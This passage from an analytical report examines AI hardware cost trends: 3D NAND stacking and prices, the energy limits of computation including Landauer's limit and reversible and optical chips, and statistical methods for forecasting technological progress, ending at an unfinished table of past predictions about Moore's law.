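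Samsung's Kinam Kim predicted in 2021 that 3D NAND would reach 1,000 layers by 2030. Mujtaba reports in *Samsung bonds two 450-layer NAND cells into one chip* that the company has since built a prototype with about 900 layers by bonding two 450-layer stacks, and still aims for 1,000 around 2030. At the pace of 2022 to 2026, products would not reach 1,000 layers until about 2032. Bonding could bring that date forward, but both wafers have to go through most of the manufacturing process, so it would do little to lower the cost per bit.

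Jones's cost model suggested that the cost per bit might stop falling beyond 400 layers. Manufacturers have only just reached that number, so it is too early to know whether he was right.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The figures above are manufacturing costs. Prices also depend on supply and demand, and NAND prices have gone through the same kind of boom as DRAM prices.

In 2023, so much NAND was unsold that factories ran at only about 60% of capacity. Patel and colleagues expected the resulting cuts in investment to cause a shortage in about a year and a half. Prices did start rising in 2025, as AI companies bought more storage. Late that year, the spot price (the price for immediate delivery) of a common 512-gigabit chip jumped 17% in one week to $6.46, according to TrendForce.

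The increases continued in 2026. Revenue at the five largest manufacturers rose 77% in the second quarter, to $68.9 billion, according to *삼성·SK는 낸드 고적층 경쟁…日 키옥시아·엔비디아는 HBM 보완* (권, 2026). Two years earlier, Counterpoint had forecast revenue of $93 billion for the entire market in all of 2030.

Spot prices reversed in the autumn, falling about 20% in two weeks as Chinese cloud companies ordered fewer drives and consumers put off purchases, according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026). The 512-gigabit chip fell by as much as 32% from the previous quarter, to $14.30, but still cost 2.2 times as much as in late 2025. The remaining increase cancels more than three years of cost reductions at 21% a year.

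Contract prices, which large buyers agree in advance, have been slower to fall. In October, TrendForce forecast that they would rise 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq. By November, it expected contract prices to start falling in the second quarter of 2027, one quarter earlier than it had previously forecast.

### Disks and tape

3D NAND has been unusual compared with other kinds of storage. The price of consumer hard disks fell from $46 per terabyte in 2010 to $14.40 in 2022, or about 9% a year, according to Zheng and colleagues. They expect it to fall about 10% a year from now on. A new method that heats each spot on the disk as it writes is helping to pack data more tightly.

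The decline in magnetic tape prices has slowed more sharply. The price per terabyte fell from $46.90 in 2013 to $11.30 in 2021, or about 16% a year. The next generation, in 2025, doubled the capacity of a cartridge but also nearly doubled its price, so the price per terabyte fell only to $10.40, or about 2% a year.

Flash is still much more expensive than disk, even after improving faster for a decade. At $14.30 for 512 gigabits, a terabyte of flash costs about $223 before the manufacturer builds it into a drive, while Zheng and colleagues put disks at about $20 per terabyte in 2025.

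Flash is cheap compared with HBM, though. At that price, it costs about 3 cents per gigabit, against $1.89 for the HBM in a B200, so AI companies are looking for ways to keep more data in flash. In a test described by 권, Kioxia and Nvidia connected 144 SSDs to a rack of 72 GPUs, giving the rack 1.1 million gigabytes of storage, about 80 times its HBM capacity. Flash is far too slow to replace HBM, but it can hold data that the GPUs need less often.

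### Can processors be stacked in the same way?

The history of NAND supports the view that a new method can continue a trend after the old method reaches its limit. A forecaster who knew only the limits of flat cells would have predicted that flash would stop getting cheaper, and would have been wrong by about a factor of ten within a decade. Stacking may not do the same for AI processors, which differ from flash in two important ways.

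One difference is that each layer costs more in logic than in flash. A manufacturer can make hundreds of layers of flash cells with one pattern of holes because every layer is the same. Logic circuits have a different pattern of transistors and wires at each level, so the manufacturer has to print most levels separately. In the cost model, b for logic would be nearly as large as the cost of an ordinary chip, so stacking would save little per transistor.

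The stacked transistors that chip makers plan for the 2030s can achieve some of this saving, because their two layers can share some of the printing. But Jones's roadmap for logic stops at two layers, while flash already had more than 100 when he made it. He expected these transistors by 2025, so they are also well behind schedule.

Stacking layers also heats flash memory less than it heats a processor. A flash cell needs no power to keep its data, and a flash chip reads or writes only a small fraction of its cells at a time, so extra layers add a lot of storage but not much heat. The transistors in a busy processor switch constantly, and the heat from each new layer has to escape through the same surface.

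An H100 draws about 700 watts. A stack of 100 similar layers, all working at full speed, would draw 70,000 watts, as much as 35 electric heaters, in an area of about 8 square centimetres. No existing cooling system could remove that much heat from so small an area. To keep the stack at 700 watts, each layer would have to do about 1% as much work, so the stack would be no faster than a single layer.

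Stacking could still help processors by shortening the wires between circuits or by placing memory directly above the arithmetic units. Chip makers have told Semiconductor Engineering that they plan to apply what they learned from NAND to other stacked chips. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2026), however, treats stacking flash with AI processors as a long-term goal that depends on solving heat and packaging problems. The number of useful layers in a processor depends on how much energy each operation takes.

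## Energy per operation and its physical limits

Every operation uses some electricity, so computation would cost something even if chips were free. Electricity is still a small part of the total cost. But energy use also limits how fast chips can run, as became clear when Dennard scaling ended.

### Why electricity sets a floor under cost

The cost of an operation has two parts:

cost per operation = chip price / operations over the chip's life + electricity price × energy per operation

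Cheaper chips reduce the cost of hardware but not the cost of the electricity to run it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) compares the two costs for Nvidia's H100. (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips.) An H100 that draws 700 watts for five years uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $3,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip itself cost $30,000.

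The table shows what the same amount of work would cost if chips got cheaper but each operation still used as much energy.

| Gain in price-performance | Chips | Electricity | Total | Fall in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 | – |
| 10-fold | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | 5.5-fold |
| 100-fold | $300 | $3,000 | $3,300 | 10-fold |
| Free chips | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 | 11-fold |

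If energy efficiency stayed the same, electricity would start to cost more than the chips after a tenfold gain in price-performance, which takes about eight years at 33% a year. Efficiency gains would delay this, because price-performance has to grow ten times as much as efficiency before electricity becomes the larger cost.

Energy efficiency has so far grown faster than speed per dollar, so electricity's share of the cost has tended to fall. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, for the fastest Nvidia datacentre GPU of each year, 16-bit speed per watt (operations per joule, since a watt is one joule per second) grew 55.4% a year, while speed per dollar grew about 38%.

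Lower profit margins on chips could quickly raise electricity's share of computing costs. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, and that electricity costs about $4,400 over five years. Epoch AI estimates that the chip costs $6,400 to make. If Nvidia sold it at that price, electricity would account for about 40% of the total, even before the cost of cooling.

Operators could save energy by running chips more slowly, because a slower chip can work at a lower voltage, and each transistor then uses less energy when it switches. At today's prices, this would leave expensive hardware underused.

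### Landauer's limit

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 kelvins), the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ because they leave out the ln 2. This hardly affects their results, since they take the energy of a real switch from other studies.

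Ordinary computation routinely erases information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of an addition whose answer is 4. Once the computer discards the inputs, nobody can tell whether they were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. Under the laws of thermodynamics, the erased information must end up as disorder in the surroundings, in the form of heat.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, or 250 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. Part of the gap exists because each operation switches thousands of transistors, but each switch also uses far more energy than the minimum.

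One reason chips need more energy per operation than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 is that thermal noise occasionally flips a bit. In a simple model, the chance of this is e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. If E were only kT ln 2, the chance would be one half, so the bit would be random. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at about 1.8 billion clock cycles per second, so there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances for an error each second. There would be about 600 errors per second at 40 kT, but only about one every nine days at 60 kT. Reliable switching therefore needs about 60 kT, nearly 90 times Landauer's limit.

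Wires use much more energy, because to send a signal, a transistor has to charge the wire that leads to the next one. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, with a capacitance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. Charging that wire to 0.7 volts and discharging it uses about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 8,000 times Landauer's limit. Shrinking transistors shortens the wires, but their capacitance per metre has barely changed in 15 years.

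### The ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues combined these two losses to estimate how efficient conventional chips could become:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The low and high values in the table are based on 4-bit numbers and at least one charged wire per switch. The middle column is their geometric mean.

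| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, joules | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches (or wires) per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance, farads per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Length of each wire, nanometres | 12.5 | 49 | 190 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

The number of switches comes from a real circuit design. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of them switch in a given cycle, which gives the low value of 30. The high value allows for control circuits and other overhead. An H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs.

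In theory, the voltage could be as low as 0.036 volts. At that level, though, a switched-on transistor would carry only about four times as much current as one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel out the energy saved. The model leaves out leakage because newer transistor designs have reduced it so much. 80 billion older transistors would leak about 520 watts in total, while the same number of newer ones could leak about 0.01 watts.

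With the middle values, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because a high value for either switching or wires is enough to make an operation use a lot of energy.

The estimate of the ceiling has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. For comparison with an H100's 16-bit speed, the ceiling is divided by 16, because a 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one. This gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Within one standard deviation, the remaining gain ranges from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

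The published range for wires, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, has a small error. It matches the formula only if the voltage is not squared. Squaring the voltage gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The central estimate is close to what the correct formula gives, so the error is probably only in the table.

A bigger weakness is that the model leaves out main memory. Ho and colleagues cite about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules to read one bit from DRAM, so reading a 16-bit number takes 8 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. At the ceiling, a chip could do more than 20,000 operations with that energy. Unless memory also became far more efficient, programs that do little arithmetic on each number they read would stay far below the ceiling. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt grew only 19.4% a year, about a third as fast as arithmetic.

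At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would power about 10²² 16-bit operations on a chip at the ceiling. The earlier example of a 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run would need about $570 of electricity on such a chip at full speed, compared with about $117,000 on H100s. At the ceiling, electricity would cost more than the chips only after price-performance had risen about 2,000-fold, which would take about 27 years at 33% a year.

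### How fast efficiency is growing

Chips would reach the ceiling by about 2036 if growth continued at 55.4% a year, but that rate includes the one-time gains from 16-bit numbers and tensor cores. Nvidia's specifications show slower growth among chips that already had both.

| GPU | 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | Power, watts | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
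| A100 (2020) | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 700 | 1.41 |
| B300 (2025) | 2,250 | 1,100 | 2.05 |

Energy efficiency grew about 22% a year from the V100 to the B300, but only 13% a year from the H100 to the B300. The B300 is still about 140 times less efficient than the physical limit allows. At 22% a year, chips would take 25 years to reach that limit, so efficiency growth is more likely to slow gradually than to stop soon.

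Better transistors alone improve energy efficiency even more slowly. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's latest research chip is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2 nm chip from 2021. That is about 11% a year, and IBM expects it may take up to five years to bring the technology to market.

### Cannell's forecast for 2028

In 2021, Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and the physical limits of computing, gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would do about 100 times as many. He expected smaller transistors to improve efficiency about twofold and better low-precision matrix units to improve it about fivefold.

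A language model's rough estimate, published in late 2025, put the efficiency gain so far at about 2.9-fold for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. The specifications support it. At 16 bits, the B200 is about 2.9 times as efficient as the A100, which was Nvidia's best datacentre chip when Cannell made his forecast, and the B300 is 2.6 times as efficient.

At the pace implied by the 2.9-fold estimate, 16-bit efficiency would have grown about 6.5-fold by the end of 2028. To grow tenfold by then, it would have to rise about 56% a year from the B300 onwards. Rubin could provide some of this growth, but if it drew twice as much power as the B300, its 3.6-fold gain in 4-bit speed would make it only 1.8 times as efficient at that precision.

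If operations on shorter numbers count, the tenfold gain has already happened. The B300 does about 12.7 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, 16 times the A100's 16-bit figure. Cannell did expect much of the gain to come from low-precision units, but a 4-bit operation does less work than a 16-bit one. For numbers of the same length, his central forecast will probably turn out somewhat too high.

Cannell also expected energy to largely determine how many operations a dollar buys. That has not happened yet, since an H100 costs ten times as much as its electricity.

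### Reversible computing

The ceiling applies only to digital chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat. A reversible computer would recover and reuse most of that energy.

Landauer thought that a computer could avoid erasing information only by filling its memory with old results. In 1973, his colleague Charles Bennett found another way. The computer runs a calculation forward, copies the answer, then runs the calculation backward until its memory returns to its original state. This takes twice as long, although Bennett later showed how to save much of that time by using slightly more memory.

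On a real chip, the main benefit comes from recovering the charge on the wires. A conventional chip applies the full voltage at once, and the sudden current wastes energy in the wire's resistance. An adiabatic chip raises the voltage gradually. The energy it loses each time it charges a wire is then roughly

(resistance × capacitance / charging time) × capacitance × voltage²

so doubling the charging time halves the loss. A resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum, then takes the charge back for the next operation. But the chip can recover the charge only if it still has the information about which wires are charged. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for such circuits, notes that erasing this information costs the whole switching energy, not just Landauer's minimum.

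Running a chip at half speed halves its energy per operation, so its power falls to a quarter. Twice as many chips could then do the same work for half the electricity, as FirstPrinciples explains. At current prices, this would save $1,500 of electricity per H100 but add $30,000 of hardware. Doubling the number of chips pays off only when electricity costs more than twice as much as the chips, which would take a 20-fold gain in price-performance with no gain in energy efficiency.

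The London company Vaire Computing has built the most advanced demonstration so far. In August 2025, its Ice River test chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. In May, Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim that early tests suggested a saving of half. According to eeNews Europe, the company used an old 22 nm process and simple logic, mostly adders and circuits that shift bits. Vaire wants its second chip to compete with ordinary ones on performance, power and area.

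Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Large reversible chips are still a long way off. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), DeBenedictis counts about a dozen programmes that built adiabatic test chips, none of which led to a commercial product. The main obstacle seems to have been energy lost in the inductors, the coils that store energy in the resonator. Almost as much power flows through a reversible chip as through an ordinary one, and the inductors must absorb and return all of it about a billion times a second. Superconducting inductors could store more energy, but a chip like the B200 would need hundreds of layers of them. DeBenedictis sees a more realistic use in the low-power chips that control quantum computers, which already operate at very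 low temperatures.

Cooling a chip does not avoid Landauer's limit either. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that can flip at −269°C using about five times the minimum energy the limit sets at that temperature. The limit is about 72 times lower there than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use about 72 times as much energy as the bit gives off. The total would still be about five times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators are much less efficient.

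### Optical and analog computing

Analog computers represent numbers as continuous physical quantities, such as voltages or the brightness of light. In an electronic version, each parameter is stored as the conductance of a small component. Applying a voltage to the component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. The currents add up where the wires meet, so the circuit multiplies and adds without switching any transistors.

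An optical processor does the same with light. It encodes the inputs in beams that pass through components representing the matrix, and detectors read the sums at the other end. With a 64 × 64 matrix, the processor performs 4,096 multiplications but converts only 64 inputs and 64 outputs. Doubling the matrix's width and height quadruples the number of multiplications but only doubles the number of conversions.

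Those conversions can still use most of the energy. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) models a converter's power as doubling with each extra bit, so converting 8-bit numbers takes 16 times as much power as converting 4-bit ones. The laser also has to make up for lost light, so it needs ten times the power if 90% is lost on the way. The processor still has to fetch its data from ordinary memory, which uses as much energy as before.

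Efficiency figures for optical chips depend heavily on what they include. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives 160 trillion operations per joule for a chip called Taichi, counting only what happens on the chip. A more complete system, PACE, achieves 4.21 trillion if its laser's energy is excluded and 2.38 trillion if it is included. The lower figure is still above the H100's 1.41 trillion, but the H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and covers a complete processor with its memory.

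The company Lightmatter has run standard AI models, including the language model BERT, on an optical processor. Physics World reports that the processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. That is close to the efficiency of the A100 of 2020. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes the work as a look ahead and identifies connecting millions of chips as the problem to solve today.

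Analog devices can also solve equations by feeding their output back into their input. To solve x = 0.5x + 3, a device halves the signal on each pass and adds 3, which gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that do this with microwaves and light for whole systems of equations. The method works only if errors shrink on each pass. Noise, lost signal and differences between supposedly identical components still limit the precision of such devices, and converting signals to and from digital form uses much of the energy they save.

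## How well technology trends can be forecast

The mechanisms behind hardware progress show where each source of gains may run out, but not when engineers will find a replacement. A forecaster can instead check how well statistical extrapolation has worked on past data for computers and other technologies.

### Two rules for falling costs

The simpler rule generalises Moore's law. It assumes that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year:

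cost = starting cost × e^(−m × years)

where m sets the speed of the decline.

The other rule, Wright's law, dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing by Theodore Wright. It assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. A product that costs $100 after 1,000 units would cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

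Under Moore's law, a buyer who waits gets a lower price regardless of what anyone else does, but under Wright's law, prices fall only if production continues, and they fall faster if production speeds up.

### Testing the rules on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other rules on 62 technologies with at least ten years of data each, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened later.

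Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on annual production, which reflects economies of scale rather than learning, did worse over short periods. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison. With so few data points, the extra variable mostly fitted noise. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

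The two leading rules, Moore's law and Wright's law, are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(r × years), then Moore's law implies Wright's law with w = m/r. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives figures that show this for transistors. Over 38 years, the cost of a transistor fell about 39% a year while cumulative production grew about 79% a year. Those rates imply a w of 0.86, close to the direct estimate of 0.85. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore went with a 44% fall in transistor cost, compared with 38% for DRAM.

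Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when annual production is erratic, because one year's boom or slump changes the total only a little. In tests on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though they used the true figures for future production when testing Wright's law. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, which adds another source of error.

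The data also can't show which way the causation runs. Making more units may lower the cost, but a lower cost also leads people to buy more. If the second effect is the main one, increasing production would do little to make a technology cheaper.

### Wright's law and AI chips

The difference between Wright's law and Moore's law matters for AI because growth in AI chip sales may slow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grows 49%. If cumulative production grows as fast as sales, these rates give a w of 0.44, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of computing power by about 26%. If sales growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, Wright's law would predict 19% annual growth in performance per dollar, while Moore's law would still predict 49%.

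Recent data don't support such a close link over short periods. In 2023, sales of computing power were growing about sixfold a year, yet performance per dollar hardly rose. Wright's law describes production costs, but the price buyers pay also includes the manufacturer's profit, and a rush of orders can keep that price high.

It is also unclear which production to count. Forecasters have to decide whether different versions of a technology share what their makers learn. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, lists this among the main uncertainties in such forecasts. AI chips use the same manufacturing processes as phone chips, and the four largest designers of AI chips took only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon in 2025. If most of the learning happens in those shared processes, a slowdown in AI spending would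 matter less than the calculation suggests.

The two rules give nearly the same forecast if AI spending keeps growing as before. If spending slows, Moore's law is probably too optimistic, but nobody has measured by how much.

### How forecast errors grow

A forecast also needs a range. Forecasters usually get one by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and measuring how far the points scatter around it. This assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year.

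Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

In this model, shocks are permanent. If costs double in a bad year, the model predicts that they will then fall at the old rate from the higher level. Shocks accumulate, so the forecast becomes less certain with each year ahead.

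Suppose a forecaster has a record of m yearly changes and looks h years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, the average squared error of the forecast is

K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term, h, comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can predict. The second, h²/m, comes from error in the estimated trend. An error in the yearly rate throws the forecast off in proportion to the horizon, so the squared forecast error grows with h². A longer record reduces this error. The two terms are equal when the horizon equals the length of the record, and at longer horizons the second term is larger.

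Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind, so shocks cancelled out less than independent shocks would. Correcting for this with a correlation parameter of 0.63 brought the predicted errors close to the actual ones.

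Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also improved as they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest they tested in detail, so old data were still useful even though the technologies had changed. At horizons beyond 11 years, some evidence suggested that progress was slower than forecast, but few technologies had enough data to test this.

Technologies that improve quickly are also less predictable. K was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, compared with less than 0.1 for most of the chemicals. Forecasts for computer hardware, which improves quickly, therefore have wide ranges.

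### A ten-year range for AI chips

The same method gives a range for the price-performance of AI chips. The longest record, from Del Sozzo and colleagues, covers 18 years, during which 16-bit speed per dollar grew about 44% a year in constant dollars. The alternative is Epoch AI's record of what buyers paid from 2023 to 2025, in which price-performance grew 49% a year. Neither study reports K, so the calculation uses the value for transistors, 0.24, for both.

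For the 18-year record, the formula gives a variance of 0.24² × (10 + 100/18) = 0.90. Correcting for correlated shocks raises this to 1.61, so the standard deviation is about 1.27. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, which is 2.09 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about eight.

| | 18-year record | 3-year record |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 44% | 49% |
| Central forecast for ten years | 38-fold | 54-fold |
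| Term for future shocks (h) | 10 | 10 |
| Term for error in the trend (h²/m) | 5.6 | 33.3 |
| 90% range | 5-fold to 310-fold | 2-fold to 1,400-fold |
| Same range as growth per year | 17% to 77% | 7% to 107% |

The two central forecasts are fairly close, but the three-year record gives a much less certain estimate of the long-run trend. Uncertainty about that trend accounts for most of the uncertainty in the forecast based on three years of data, while most of the uncertainty in the forecast based on the longer record comes from future shocks.

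Even this calculation understates the uncertainty of forecasting from such a short record. Three calendar years contain only two year-to-year changes. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. The calculation also takes K from a much longer record. If K had come from three yearly changes, the 90% range would run from operations becoming six times as expensive to becoming 18,000 times cheaper.

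Epoch AI's own confidence interval gives a much narrower ten-year range, 22-fold to 159-fold, because it does not allow for shocks after 2025.

The result depends strongly on K. The steps of 23% and 91% suggest a value of about 0.31. With that value, the range for the 18-year record widens to between 2.6-fold and 570-fold.

The central forecast may also be too high, because the 44% trend includes the one-time gains from 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores. Using the older 32-bit trend of 33% a year, which has a 15-year record, gives a central gain of 17-fold and a range of about 2-fold to 150-fold. The statistical model doesn't account for which sources of progress are running out, so a forecaster has to adjust for that separately.

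### Do trends outlive their technologies?

The case for extrapolating further rests on the idea that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits. The best-known advocate of this idea is the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, a talk from the early 2000s, he called Moore's law the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller, and then transistors replaced them. He expected another technology to replace flat integrated circuits in the same way.

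On one view, each technology improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on the computing needs of genetics, describes the long exponential trends in computing as several overlapping S-curves. A forecaster who studies only one technology therefore sees its progress slowing and misses the newer technology that could continue the trend.

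Flash memory followed this pattern when stacked cells replaced flat ones, and so did AI hardware when parallel processors replaced faster single cores.

Kurzweil claimed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that growth in technology is "double" exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. In Nordhaus's data, the annual growth in computations per dollar did rise, from 45% before 1980 to 90% afterwards. But GPU studies covering the years since 2006 mostly find rates of 30 to 50%, so growth has since slowed.

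One objection to Kurzweil's argument is that his chart of computing since 1890 used 49 well-known machines. People remember a machine because it was unusually good for its time, so someone who selects machines afterwards can easily end up with a smooth curve. Nordhaus's collection of 253 devices shows only a modest improvement over hand calculation before the 1940s. A logarithmic chart covering a century also hides slow periods, such as 1975 to 1985, that would make a ten-year forecast badly wrong.

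Survivorship bias is a more general problem. People analyze computing this way because it kept improving, so its five successful technologies in a row are weak evidence of how often a replacement arrives in time. The statistical studies have the same weakness. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They could identify those 13 only from the whole record, which a forecaster at the start would not have had. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their database, which comes from published experience curves, is not a representative sample. The error ranges therefore apply to technologies that keep improving and leave out some of the risk that a trend ends.

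The S-curve argument also doesn't specify when the next curve will start. A replacement technology that arrives ten years late still fits the trend on a chart covering a century, but it doesn't help someone forecasting the next decade. Stacked transistors, reversible chips and optical processors may all matter eventually, though none is close to replacing the chips that AI companies buy now.

### The rising effort behind steady progress

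A steady trend can conceal a growing effort to maintain it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide progress into two parts:

growth rate = research effort × research productivity

For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the growth rate of transistor density with the effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, doubling density on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, research productivity, meaning each researcher's contribution to that growth, must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. Over those 43 years, the number of researchers grew about 7% a year and productivity halved roughly every ten years.

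Exponential progress has required exponential growth in effort. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of the study, objects to calling this "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling therefore adds vastly more transistors per unit of area than the first one did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. According to the commentary, there is also no reason to treat exponential growth as normal. This is a reasonable objection to the wording, but it doesn't help a forecaster extend the trend.

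The figures give a rough idea of what would happen if effort stopped growing. Suppose productivity falls only as density rises, at the rate seen in the past. Growth would then slow gradually:

growth rate after t years = initial rate / (1 + 0.067 × t)

| Years after effort stops growing | Density if effort had kept growing | Density with constant effort | Doubling time with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
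| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 years |
| 10 | 32 | 14 | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 1,024 | 81 | 4.7 years |

Progress would continue, but after 20 years chips would be less than a tenth as dense as they would be if the old trend held. Anything that lets researchers do more, such as better design software, counts as extra effort in this model and would delay the slowdown.

The model may still be too optimistic. It predicts that the doubling time would reach six years after 30 years of constant research effort. Density growth in the densest chips on sale slowed to about that pace between 2020 and 2025, even though chip companies kept increasing their research spending. Research productivity seems to have fallen faster than before, at least for density. Some of the effort may have gone into improvements that density does not measure, such as packaging and chip design.

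Chip factories have also become more expensive. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, under which the cost of building one doubles about every four years, or grows 19% a year. Chip companies could afford this while their sales were growing quickly. Part of the regularity of Moore's law came from companies using it as a shared schedule for their research, which they can keep to only while enough of them can pay for it.

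### How past hardware forecasts turned out

The forecasts for clock speed were much too high. The 2005 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors projected that processors would pass 10 gigahertz in 2008 and 15 gigahertz in 2010. Intel's mainstream processors were still below 4 gigahertz in both years. The roadmap had extended a trend after its main cause, Dennard scaling, had stopped working.

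Kurzweil's forecasts have a mixed record. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. That was correct if graphics cards count. AMD's Radeon HD 5870, released that year for $379, could perform 2.7 trillion, though ordinary processors were far slower.

Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 in 1999 dollars would buy 20,000 trillion calculations per second in 2019. The RTX 3090, released a year later, cost $1,499, close to the same amount after inflation. It could do about 36 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 142 trillion in a 16-bit format on its tensor cores. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about 560 or 140, depending on the format. The error came from his assumption that growth would accelerate, since his forecasts for 2009 and 2019 implied a doubling every eight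 or nine months between those years.

Kurzweil's simpler claim, that computing power was doubling every 12 months, was close to the rate Nordhaus measured for the years after 1980. Kurzweil attributed this rate to chips getting twice as many transistors, each running twice as fast, every two years. The speed gains depended on Dennard scaling and ended soon after he spoke. Without them, the growth in transistor counts would double computing power every two years, close to what the later GPU studies found. A yearly doubling from 2006 to 2021 would have raised price-performance about 33,000-fold, while Epoch AI's 2022 estimate implies a gain of about 70-fold.

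People have also been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades. Moore once expected limits at one micrometre and at a quarter of a micrometre, and four later warnings gave dates or conditions clear enough to check.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
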